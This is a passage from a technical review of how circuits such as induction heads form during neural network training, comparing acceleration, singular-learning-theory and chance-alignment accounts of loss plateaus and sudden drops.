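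Steady growth through the whole plateau would still be a problem for the argument. If two components each grow at a constant pace, regardless of each other's quality, their product grows with the square of time. The loss then falls slowly at first and faster later, even though neither component speeds up the other's learning. Distinguishing this from mutual reinforcement requires measuring how fast the components themselves grow.

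### Which measures could tell the difference?

Restricted and excluded loss are poorly suited to this because they respond nonlinearly to a circuit's strength. If the correct answer's lead over 112 wrong ones grew at a constant pace, the cross-entropy loss would at first fall in nearly a straight line, then flatten out. A bend in the loss curve is therefore weak evidence of how the circuit grew. A probe's error has the same drawback and also depends on how easily a linear classifier can read the feature.

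In modular addition, a better measure would be the sizes of the five waves, taken separately in the matrix that reads in the numbers and the matrix that produces the scores. On a logarithmic plot, exponential growth is a straight line and steady growth is a curve that flattens. Nanda and colleagues computed the sizes of all the waves in both matrices to track how concentrated they were on a few frequencies, which increased sharply during cleanup. Gopalani and Hu's attention share could also be used while it is still small. Neither study seems to have fitted a growth curve.

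The optimiser also complicates the picture, because a component trained with Adam can grow at a constant rate while its gradient increases. The main experiments on modular addition, running sums and algorithmic tasks all used Adam or AdamW. To see whether gradients were increasing in these networks, one would have to record them as well as the weights.

Barak and colleagues came closest to doing so, because the Fourier gap is a property of the gradient and most of their networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Their informal explanation of the hidden progress treats the gradient as fixed, which would make the relevant weights grow at a constant pace. But when they trained a single neuron with a sine-shaped activation function and computed the exact gap, it was positive at the start and grew during training. So the gradient became more strongly weighted toward the relevant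 bits as the neuron learned, as we would expect from the acceleration argument. They write that their theory does not capture this growth, and they did not try to describe how their measure of weight movement changes over time.

A check against the reduced model of Gibson and colleagues gives a different result. Its two attention parameters at first grew in proportion to time, because each had a small gradient of its own. This doesn't rule out acceleration later on the plateau. If each parameter grows at a rate *c* + *kx*, where *x* is the size of the other, and both start at zero, then both equal (*c*/*k*)(*e*^(*kt*) − 1). At *kt* = 0.2, this curve is only 11% above a straight line. At *kt* = 3, it is more than six times as high as the line. Measurements from early in a plateau would therefore show steady growth whether or not the components reinforce each other, and only later measurements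 could show whether they do.

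## Can a circuit form without a visible drop in the loss?

A circuit can form suddenly without a visible drop in the loss, because the loss curve averages over many predictions. Suppose a network has to learn 100 skills over 100,000 training steps, each accounting for 1% of its starting loss. The loss on each skill stays flat for a while, then falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value within 2,000 steps. If one drop comes every 1,000 steps, neighbouring drops overlap, and the total loss falls in nearly a straight line, by 1% of its starting value every 1,000 steps.

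If the drops come at random times instead, a stretch of 10,000 steps contains 10 of them on average, usually between 7 and 13. The line becomes uneven but has no long plateau. If half the drops come in the first 10,000 steps, the total falls quickly at first and then slowly, as most real loss curves do.

A skill produces a visible drop in the total loss if it accounts for much more of the loss than the other skills do. At the steepest point, learning a skill that accounts for 1% of the starting loss removes about 0.55% of the starting loss per 1,000 steps, roughly half of what all the skills together remove. A skill that accounts for 20% would remove 11% per 1,000 steps, which is easy to see. Many small skills can also produce a visible drop if their losses fall at the same time.

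A smooth total loss curve can come from averaging many sudden drops on individual skills, or from a steady decline on every skill, so it isn't evidence of hidden drops. To find them, researchers have to plot the loss on parts of the data or look inside the network.

### Splitting the loss by digit and by trigram

In five-digit addition, the loss on individual digits dropped at different times, which left several small bumps in the total loss curve. With 15-digit numbers, Nanda and Lieberum saw 16 separate drops. The order of the drops changed from one training run to the next, although those for the first two digits of the answer tended to come first.

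The drops for the ten skip trigrams nearly coincided, so the total curve was less bumpy. Nanda and Lieberum's explanation is that the trigrams are all equally hard to predict, whereas some digits are much harder than others. One visible drop can therefore contain ten smaller ones. But ten circuits did not necessarily form, because all ten trigrams require the same kind of lookup and may share parts of the network.

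These curves are good evidence for averaging because the task defines the digits and trigrams. Nobody had to search the data for groups that happened to show a drop.

### From hidden drops to scaling laws

Nanda and Lieberum also suggested that averaging might explain scaling laws, the power laws by which loss falls as models and datasets grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a model on a similar idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.

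The basic derivation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* also assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. Let *p*ₖ be the share of predictions that need quantum *k*, *b* the loss on a prediction whose quantum is missing, and *a* the loss once the network has it. A network that has learned the *n* most common quanta then has the loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k, \qquad p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\Rightarrow\; L_n - a \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

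If α is 1, the tenth quantum is a hundredth as common as the first. After the model learns the first 10 quanta, 5.8% of the removable loss remains, and after the first 100, 0.6% remains. Each quantum still causes a sudden drop in the loss, but the later drops are too small to see.

The steps are an assumption of the model, so a smooth power law cannot confirm them. In the interview *Eric Michaud on the Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud says only that smooth average curves can "possibly" hide many small phase changes. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. For language models, they used gradients to sort predictions into skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow a power law with the expected exponent.

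Later work has connected quanta to the S-shaped learning curves of simple networks. *Position* (2025) describes a linear model with ready-made skill functions, in which learning a skill amounts to learning one mode of a deep linear network. Each skill then has its own plateau and drop during a single training run.

The two-component equations suggest that such drops should merge as training goes on. Suppose skill *k* is 1/*k*² as common as the most common skill. The average gradient on it is then 1/*k*² as large, and learning it takes *k*² times as long. If both components of every skill start at 0.01, skill *k* is half-learned at time 4.6*k*² and takes 2.2*k*² to go from 10% to 90% learned. The first few drops are well separated. Around the tenth skill, neighbouring drops are about 97 time units apart but each lasts 220, so two or three overlap. Around the hundredth skill, about 24 overlap.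 This calculation assumes plain gradient descent and skills that don't affect each other.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives a similar account, but derives a power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming one. It suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of finishing one before starting the next. The shape of the average curve also depends on how common the skills are. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), equally common situations give an exponential learning curve, and a long tail of rare ones gives a power law.

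### Searching for hidden drops with POLCA

In ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which predictions depend on the same skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) introduces POLCA, a method that looks automatically for groups of predictions that share a skill. It splits changes in loss by example, because different examples need different skills, and by direction in parameter space, because one prediction may need several skills that the network learns at different times.

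1. At regular intervals in training, the researchers compute the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions they already have.
2. For each example *x* and direction *b*, they estimate how much the network's movement along *b* between two snapshots changed the loss on *x*. They multiply the slope of that loss along *b* by the distance moved along *b*, and add a small correction for curvature.
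3. They add up these changes over time, which gives a projected loss curve for each example and direction.
4. For each direction separately, a clustering algorithm groups predictions whose curves have similar shapes.

Leaving out the correction, the split is

$$L_x(\theta_{t+1}) - L_x(\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L_x(\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that added pairs of three-digit numbers. They knew which predictions required carrying a 1, so they could check the clusters. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits of the answer but didn't isolate the carries. In the cluster with the most carries, only 51% of the predictions needed one. In the best cluster found with POLCA, 97% of the predictions needed a carry, and the cluster contained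 about three-quarters of the eligible carries.

They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and computed 30 directions. They dropped 4 because the average loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster consisted of commas after a parenthetical phrase, and another of repeated line breaks. Some clusters had sudden drops in projected loss while the ordinary loss on the same predictions stayed smooth.

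Projected loss can drop without the loss on any prediction dropping, because movement along other directions can cancel it. Projected loss along the same direction can also fall for one cluster and rise for another. On Wikipedia, it fell on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun and rose on similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. POLCA also doesn't identify the attention heads or other components involved, so a cluster is at most a hint of where to look for a circuit.

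### Would hidden drops turn up by chance?

No loss curve can count against the claim that circuits form suddenly if someone can always reply that the drops are hidden. Searching for hidden drops doesn't by itself solve this problem, because the search can create drops.

Suppose the loss on each of 10,000 predictions only fluctuates at random, and a researcher has 50 snapshots. Each prediction's loss falls most in some interval between snapshots. If the researcher groups the predictions by that interval, each group contains about 200 predictions, and its average loss falls sharply in that interval even though the model learned nothing then. Clustering loss curves by shape can produce the same effect, though less obviously. To check for this, the researcher can define a group by its content, such as carries in arithmetic, and then measure the loss on new examples of that kind or in a new training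 run.

The carry clusters pass part of this test, because the clustering algorithm never saw the carry labels. But POLCA searched up to 50 directions instead of one set of loss curves, which gave it more chances to find a good cluster, and Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings to work well on this task. Their comparison with other directions helps separate these effects.

| Directions used | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
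|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Random | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| Sharpest curvature, snapshots shuffled | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Sharpest curvature, as in POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Random directions found the carries nearly as well, so most of that success comes simply from splitting the loss. But random directions found hardly any hidden breakthroughs, so fine slicing alone doesn't produce the 35.5%, and the figure depends heavily on which directions are chosen. About nine-tenths of POLCA's directions come from snapshots taken after step 1,000, which may favour late changes, though Kangaslahti and colleagues note that a direction's breakthroughs are not directly tied to the snapshot it came from.

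Their definition of a hidden breakthrough is also loose. They find the time of greatest acceleration for each curve, and a cluster counts if the average of these times is later than step 1,000, when the total loss has flattened. The definition sets no minimum size for the change. Even a nearly straight curve with some noise has a point of greatest acceleration, so the test shows when a curve bends most, not whether it drops sharply. The formula as printed, when applied to a falling loss, also picks out the point where a drop levels off rather than where it begins.

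So the arithmetic experiment shows convincingly that an average can hide a skill. It is weaker evidence that the network learned the skill suddenly. The 35.5% is not an estimate of the share of circuits that form with a visible drop in the loss.

### When another head already does the job

Even without averaging, a circuit can form with no visible drop in the loss if the network already does the task by other means, because little loss is left for the circuit to remove.

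In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention network on a task that required working out which of three labelling rules applied. The network saw four labelled items and then had to label a fifth, and it could not copy the answer from the examples.

With one attention head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, each with a drop in loss:

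- At an accuracy of 30–40%, the network ignored the examples and relied on associations stored in its weights.
- At about 75%, it also attended to the labels in the examples, which helped it rule out some answers.
- At 100%, the first layer joined each item to its label, and the second layer read the joined pairs to identify the rule.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly and the three jumps disappeared. One head specialised in the stored associations, while the other came to use the examples. Minegishi and colleagues found that attention in the second head still changed markedly. At around step 30,000, its attention pattern resembled the one that had accompanied 75% accuracy in the one-head network, but accuracy did not jump.

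They had defined these attention measures on the one-head network rather than choosing them to find changes in the two-head network, which reduces the risk of reading structure into noise. But the measures only record where a head attends. Showing that a working circuit had formed at that point would also require removing the pattern and checking whether accuracy fell.

### Heads that change places in language models

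Researchers can follow circuits through much longer training runs in the Pythia language models, which were each trained on 300 billion tokens and have 154 saved snapshots. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with some results for models of up to 12 billion.

One of Tigges and colleagues' four tasks was to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with the right name, Ann. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before the models could do the task or at the same time. The researchers intervened on the network to check that these heads mattered for the answer. They measured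 how strongly the models preferred the right name, not the overall loss, so their results don't show whether the loss curve had a bump at that point.

Individual heads continued to change roles after a circuit had formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, lost that behaviour near the end of training just as another head gained it. Performance on the tasks and the overall steps of the name-completion algorithm stayed fairly stable. A head can therefore take up a role in a circuit with little effect even on the circuit's task.

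Tigges and colleagues think the similar timing across model sizes supports the quantization model, because the models trained on the same data, so a given skill came up equally often for all of them. This is plausible, but the models also shared a training setup, and the rule that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted for induction heads would predict similar timing from the batch size and context length alone.

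### Induction heads and attention sinks

In larger models, major changes in attention can be far apart in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares induction heads with attention sinks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Attention sinks are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

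| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| 10% of heads are attention sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 50% of heads are attention sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

In OLMo, it took 11.5 times as many tokens for half of the heads to become sinks as for three induction heads to appear. In OLMoE, which trained on the same collection of web text, the ratio was 21. Xu therefore treats the two changes as separate transitions. But the gap depends on the milestone. A tenth of OLMoE's heads were sinks after only twice as many tokens as the three induction heads took, and in Pythia both changes first appear in the same snapshot.

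Attention sinks grew gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, the share of sink heads jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring snapshots, but those snapshots are 147 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been steady. Xu reports no loss curves, so we can't tell whether either transition was visible in the loss. Attention sinks may also do little to improve predictions, in which case even a sudden change would not cause a visible drop in the loss.

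Xu counted a head as an induction head only if it gave the correct position at least 50 times as much attention as other positions. To test whether heads could pass this threshold by chance, Xu repeated the measurement in five Pythia snapshots with randomly chosen target positions. 99% of the scores were below about 2, but a few were far above 50, so the threshold doesn't rule out every chance finding. Xu also removed groups of heads and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

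Removing heads at different points in training confirms that circuits change after they form. Of all the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. Removing the Pythia heads that later lost their induction pattern reduced accuracy on an artificial repetition test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did no harm at the end of training. In OLMoE, heads that joined late became more important. Removing them reduced accuracy by 1.7 points at first and 4.3 at the end, a large drop given that the intact models scored only about 4–5% by then. But each model was trained only once, so different heads might be replaced in other runs.

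## What else can make the loss drop suddenly?

Circuits can form without a visible drop in the loss, and a loss curve can also drop when no circuit is forming. Some of these drops are artifacts of how someone plotted or measured the run, while others are real but have a different cause.

### Drops that come from the plot or the metric

Suppose the loss decays exponentially, following *e*^(−*t*/1000), where *t* is the training step. It falls fastest at the first step and then more and more slowly, so it has no plateau. But many researchers plot training on a logarithmic time axis, where steps 10 to 100 take up as much width as steps 1,000 to 10,000.

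| Training step | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

If the axis runs from step 1 to step 10,000, the loss falls by only a tenth over the first half of the plot and then drops almost to zero. It looks like a phase change because the slope on a logarithmic axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by *t*:

$$\frac{dL}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{dL}{dt} = -\frac{t}{1000}\,e^{-t/1000}$$

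This factor flattens the start of any smooth curve, and here it puts the steepest point at step 1,000. A flat start on a logarithmic time axis is therefore not evidence of a plateau unless the loss also falls faster over time on a linear axis. It does so in the two-component model with a small, equal start, but not in the single-component model. A linear axis can also hide a plateau, because a plateau and drop within the first 1% of training can look like a vertical line.

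The choice of metric can have a similar effect. Suppose a network has to produce a ten-token answer, gets each token right independently with probability *p*, and is marked correct only if all ten are right. Its chance of being marked correct is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of each token being right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
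| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

If *p* rises steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while the loss falls from the beginning. Accuracy on a single token can change even more abruptly. If a network chooses between two answers and always picks the likelier one, raising the probability of the right answer from 49% to 51% changes its choice from wrong to right but lowers its loss only from 0.71 to 0.67.

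Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that metrics of this kind make many abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. This is a strong explanation for sudden jumps in accuracy, but it doesn't explain phase changes in the loss, such as the one in Singh and colleagues' labelling task, because the loss also falls when a model improves only partially.

### Changes in the training procedure

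Lowering the learning rate can cause a real drop in loss without any new structure in the network, because the parameters jump around less near the minimum. Suppose the loss is ½θ² for one parameter θ, and random batch sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss settles at 0.026. If the learning rate then falls to 0.01, the average loss settles at 0.0025, and 90% of that drop takes about 115 steps.

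Lowering the learning rate can make the loss drop suddenly. In a well-known case, the error of the ResNets that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015 for image recognition levelled off, then fell sharply when the researchers divided the learning rate by ten. Such drops are easy to recognise if the learning-rate schedule is plotted next to the loss curve.

Instability in the optimiser is harder to spot. If the loss is ½*h*θ², each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate. When η*h* is 2.2, θ changes sign and grows by 20% at every step, and the loss grows about 38-fold in ten steps. In a real network, such steps often move the parameters to a region where the loss curves less sharply, and the loss comes back down. If the plot starts too late or is smoothed too much, this recovery can look like a sudden improvement.

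Google reported in 2022 that the loss of its largest PaLM language model had spiked about 20 times during training. The engineers restarted from a snapshot before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches. When they trained on the same batches from a different snapshot, no spike occurred, so bad data alone could not have caused the spikes. A drop that follows a spike may be a recovery rather than a new ability, which one can check by comparing the loss after the drop with its level before the spike.

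Even when a circuit does form, a change in the training data can determine when the loss drops. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) continued training small Pythia models on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads formed in none of 12 runs when these passages made up 26% or less of each batch, but in four of five runs at 28%. When Dong raised the share past the threshold at a chosen step, the heads formed after that step in all ten runs.

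### Acceleration inside a single operation

Acceleration doesn't require two components. Suppose a network has to learn one number *w*, whose target is 1, and stores it as the square of a parameter *u*. The loss is ½(1 − *u*²)², and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(1-u^2), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 4w(1-w)$$

This is the logistic equation again. If *u* starts at 0.01, *w* is still below 1% at time 1, reaches 50% at time 2.3, and goes from 10% to 90% in only 1.1 units of time. The loss plateaus and then drops, even though the network has only one parameter and no second part for it to work with. A network that stored *w* directly would learn the same number from the same data without a plateau.

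A deep linear network is just a product of weight matrices, and real networks contain many such products. The query and key matrices of an attention head are one example. One merged matrix could do the same job, so they aren't two steps of an algorithm. If both start small, the head may learn slowly where to attend and then speed up, whether or not another head depends on it. Any resulting drop in loss reflects both how the designers parameterised the network and what it had to learn.

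### Moves between regions of different complexity

Singular learning theory explains sudden changes without dividing the network into components. It is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives every possible parameter setting a posterior probability that depends on how well the setting predicts the examples so far, rather than adjusting one setting step by step. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* explains that this probability can stay concentrated in one region of parameter space for a long time and then move to another within relatively few further examples. Such a move is a phase transition in the technical sense.

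Which region wins depends on its lowest loss and on how many nearby settings do almost as well. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is *x*², the settings within ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is *x*⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom and λ is ¼. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. A low coefficient means that the parameters need little precision, which is why researchers use it as a measure of model complexity.

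After *n* examples, nearly all the posterior probability lies in the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

$$F_n \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

where ℓ is the region's lowest loss. Take a simple region with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, and a complex one with a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. With 5,000 examples, the simple region has almost all the probability. The balance tips at about 9,100 examples, where 0.01*n* equals 10 ln *n*, and the complex region's share then goes from 10% to 90% within about 500 examples. The expected loss drops accordingly. Nothing in the complex region has improved in the meantime, and no part of it has helped another part to grow. The learner just needed enough data for the lower loss to outweigh the extra complexity.

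Gradient descent differs from Bayesian learning because it makes small local moves and may never reach the region a Bayesian learner would prefer. The best evidence for a connection between them comes from very small networks. The *Dialogue* describes an experiment on networks that had to store many features in few dimensions. During ordinary training, the loss dropped sharply a few times, and the local learning coefficient changed sharply at the same times. Bayesian learning had phase transitions corresponding to these drops, as well as some that did not occur in ordinary training.

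### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. From each snapshot, they started a random walk that favours low loss and stays near the snapshot's parameters. The estimate of the coefficient is proportional to how far the walk's average loss exceeds the loss at the start. If moving in most directions barely changes the loss, the estimate is low.

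They then smoothed the curve of estimates and marked a boundary wherever its slope, measured against the logarithm of time, was close to zero. This gave five stages, which they identified before looking for changes in the model that matched each one.

| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
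| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The future heads of the induction circuit began writing to and reading from the same part of the model's internal vectors during LM2, before the circuit had any measurable effect on predictions. The previous-token heads kept improving in LM4 while the induction heads formed. Mutual reinforcement would produce this overlap in timing, but so would previous-token heads that continued to develop on their own.

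The boundaries between stages depend partly on the method. Hoogland and colleagues list several choices that affect them: the spacing of the snapshots, the amount of smoothing, the use of *t* or log *t*, and the tolerance for calling a slope zero. A peak or trough in the estimates lies at the same step on either time axis. LM3 starts at a peak and ends at a trough, so its boundaries are less sensitive to the choice of axis than a boundary where the curve only slows down. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, though LM5 split in three of those runs.

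The match with internal changes is harder to evaluate as evidence. Something in a language model is always changing early in training, so anyone who looks for a change in a given interval is likely to find one. Hoogland and colleagues did not compare their boundaries with arbitrary ones, and they leave establishing a causal link to future work. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss. Most snapshots are not at a minimum, and nobody has a theory of why the estimates are stable anyway.

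These stages come from the complexity estimates, and their boundaries are not clearly visible in the language model's loss. LM4 also lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. The experiment therefore supports a link between complexity and internal change much more than it supports a Bayesian explanation of drops in the loss.

A second experiment has clearer steps in the loss. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression, where each example contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a new random rule. In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to output values near zero, which is the best guess if it ignores the pairs. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the pairs. Both ends of this second stage are visible in the loss. The first improvement didn't require a circuit for looking anything up, because the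 model only had to shrink its outputs.

### Does learning in several components explain the stages?

In an online exchange about these results, one critic argued that multi-component learning explains them completely and makes stronger predictions. A model can't learn common sequences of three or four tokens until it can use positions, and it can't form an induction head until it has a previous-token head. Each ability would follow an S-shaped curve, as in the analysis by Jermyn and Shlegeris, and would improve rapidly once the component it needs has formed. The critic added that almost any test for large changes in the network would have found the same stages.

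A defender of the theory replied that it had led to a less obvious prediction. In 2023, before the experiments, he had used the free-energy formula to predict stages in which the loss hardly changes while the complexity falls. Hoogland and colleagues found one such stage, LM3, in the language model and two in the regression model. During those two stages, many weights in the layers that rescale the internal vectors went to zero. Standard measures of curvature missed three of the regression model's four stage boundaries.

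The critic's account explains the order of the language model's stages well. But much of that order is a one-way sequence, so it is not evidence of mutual reinforcement. The account also does not explain why complexity falls, because in the simplest models of the acceleration argument a network only adds structure.

However, the free-energy formula allows many kinds of moves. A move lowers the free energy if the loss falls enough to outweigh the extra complexity, or if the complexity falls while the loss stays the same. If we ignore the smaller terms, the formula rules out a move that raises the complexity without lowering the loss. Such a stage would count against applying the theory to gradient descent, but noisy estimates could make it hard to confirm. Hoogland and colleagues also say that nobody has a full theoretical account of the stages in which complexity falls.

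### One lucky alignment

Dong proposes that a circuit forms in a rare event. All the missing components have to line up in a single attempt, and getting all but one of them right brings no benefit. If each component lines up by chance in one attempt out of ten, a circuit with three missing components needs about 1,000 attempts on average, and one with five needs about 100,000. Dong writes the rate of formation as

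$$J = N \,\nu\, \sigma(c)\, e^{-\beta K} - D$$

*N* is the number of places where the circuit could form, ν is the frequency of attempts, and *K* is the number of components that still have to line up. σ(*c*) grows with the share *c* of training data on which the circuit helps, β measures how much each missing component hinders an attempt, and *D* is the rate at which partial or finished structure breaks down. The plateau is then the time before an attempt succeeds rather than a period of slow growth, and the loss drops when one does.

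This account fits tasks in which a partial solution gives no information, such as the parity task of Barak and colleagues. In Dong's version, small transformers had to learn one component for each relevant bit. Dong built some of the components first, through a series of easier tasks, and then measured how long the network took to learn the full task. With three components missing, the median waits were:

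| Components in the circuit | Already built | Median wait in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 |

The longer waits are 1.19 and 1.37 times the shortest. Dong concludes that the wait depends on the number of missing components, not on the size of the circuit. But each cell had only 8 to 16 runs, and the confidence intervals all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so a twofold difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

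The acceleration argument leads to almost the same prediction. In the product model, a finished component has a quality of about 1 and barely changes the gradients on the others. If three components start at 0.1 and the rest are finished, the product reaches one half after 9.1 units of time in a three-component circuit and after about 8.4 in a five-component one. The comparison is evidence against theories in which even finished components lengthen the wait, but it isn't evidence for chance alignment over mutual reinforcement.

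Dong's removal experiment has the same limitation. It covered seven abilities in three sizes of Pythia model. The analysis used the 32 combinations of model, snapshot and ability in which at least two attention heads were individually necessary. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. If each component contributed an equal share, between 50% and 83% should have remained. But Dong counted a head as a component because removing it destroyed the ability, so the large loss was partly a result of how the heads were selected. A finished circuit whose components' effects multiply would also fail when one is missing, even if it had formed gradually.

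The clearest evidence for chance is how much the waiting times vary. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the wait is memoryless, so a network that has trained for 10,000 steps without success is no closer to it than one that has just started. Dong ran 60 networks at each of several difficulty levels. On easy settings, they all succeeded at about the same time, with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. On the hardest settings, the spread was close to that of a memoryless process.

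Those hard runs used a different task, and Dong found afterwards that the networks had not learned it as intended. The networks had to predict the sum of the previous *K* tokens, modulo 64, at certain positions. When two such positions were next to each other, the network could get the same result from only two tokens by doubling the last token and subtracting the one *K* + 1 places back. When Dong tested the networks where this shortcut fails, accuracy was 6% with three components and 1.5% with four, the latter being about the level of random guessing. Dong withdrew the measurements of cost per component from these runs but kept the result about waiting times. The runs also show how a network can learn a task suddenly by forming a different mechanism from the one its designers intended.

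The paper is a preprint, and its only author, Dong, is an independent researcher. Its physical derivation assumes without proof that random fluctuations let the network thoroughly explore the surrounding region of parameter space in a short time relative to the wait before the circuit forms. The parity networks of Barak and colleagues seem to conflict with chance alignment, because their relevant weights grew steadily during the plateau. Dong suggests that this steady growth happens when batches are large enough to reveal the weak signal.

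In language models, chance may play a smaller role. Dong found that induction heads in five Pythia models reached the halfway mark after about 1.24 times as many steps as previous-token heads. This ratio predicted the timing in six other models with a median error of 5%. But only about a fifth of the steps before the induction heads' halfway mark came after the previous-token heads had formed, so even a purely random final stage would have affected the timing only modestly.

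### Where the predictions differ

All three accounts allow a plateau followed by a drop, but they differ in what should happen during the plateau and what determines its length. The predictions of singular learning theory assume that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, which nobody has shown for language models.

| Observation | Acceleration argument | Singular learning theory | Chance alignment |
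|---|---|---|---|
| Missing components before the drop | They grow faster and faster | No prediction | They make no lasting progress |
| Effect of a half-built component | A shorter wait | No prediction | Little or none until it is finished |
| Smaller initial weights | A longer wait | Little effect | No direct effect |
| Same initial weights, different data order | A similar wait | A similar wait | A very different wait |
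| Larger batches, wait in steps | About the same | Shorter, in proportion | Longer, if batch noise drives the alignment |

Repeating runs from the same initial weights is a better test than comparing the overall spread, because different starting values can also make the wait vary greatly under the acceleration argument, especially when three or more components are missing. Barak and colleagues found that the initial weights mattered far more than the choice of examples, which favours steady amplification in their networks. Dong's runs each started from a different random seed, so their spread can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the examples.

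The measured effects of batch size in language models don't exactly match any column. In Dong's runs, doubling the batch reduced the number of steps before induction heads formed by about 20%. The rule that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted gives a reduction of about 23%. A Bayesian learner that needed a fixed number of examples would take 50% fewer steps. If noise alone drove the alignment, larger batches should have increased the number of steps, because they weaken the noise.

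The acceleration argument fits the measurements better once the optimiser is included. With exact gradients, the batch size makes no difference. But early on the plateau, Adam in effect divides each step by the size of the batch noise. Doubling the batch reduces the noise by a factor of √2, which makes the average useful step up to √2 times as large and the wait before the drop up to 29% shorter. The measured reductions fall between zero and 29%. This agreement is only suggestive, because steady growth without mutual reinforcement would respond to batch size in the same way.

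## What happens when a component is supplied, fixed or suppressed during training?

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing part of it from a finished model. Barez and colleagues point out that any resulting damage shows that the model needs that part at that point in training, but not that the ability developed because the part formed. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) adds that a structure can develop early and lose its use, like the human tailbone, yet become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does harm. To learn how a circuit forms, researchers have to change one component during training and watch how the rest of the network develops.

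The acceleration argument implies that supplying one component should shorten the plateau, and that supplying all but one should remove it. In the scalar equations, the product of three components that each start at 0.1 takes 9.1 units of time to reach one half. It takes 2.3 units if one component is perfect from the start, and about 0.6 if two are, in which case the loss falls fastest at the first step.

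### Clamping an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues tested this in 2024 on their image-labelling task. The images were 50 handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each from a different class. They drew each example's labels at random from five possible ones, so the network couldn't memorise which label goes with which character. Their transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. After the loss dropped from its plateau, where accuracy was 50%, the network could also label characters from 100 classes it had never seen, which suggests that it had learned a general lookup.

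A toy model motivated the experiment. It learns three vectors whose product has to match a target, with stars marking the target vectors:

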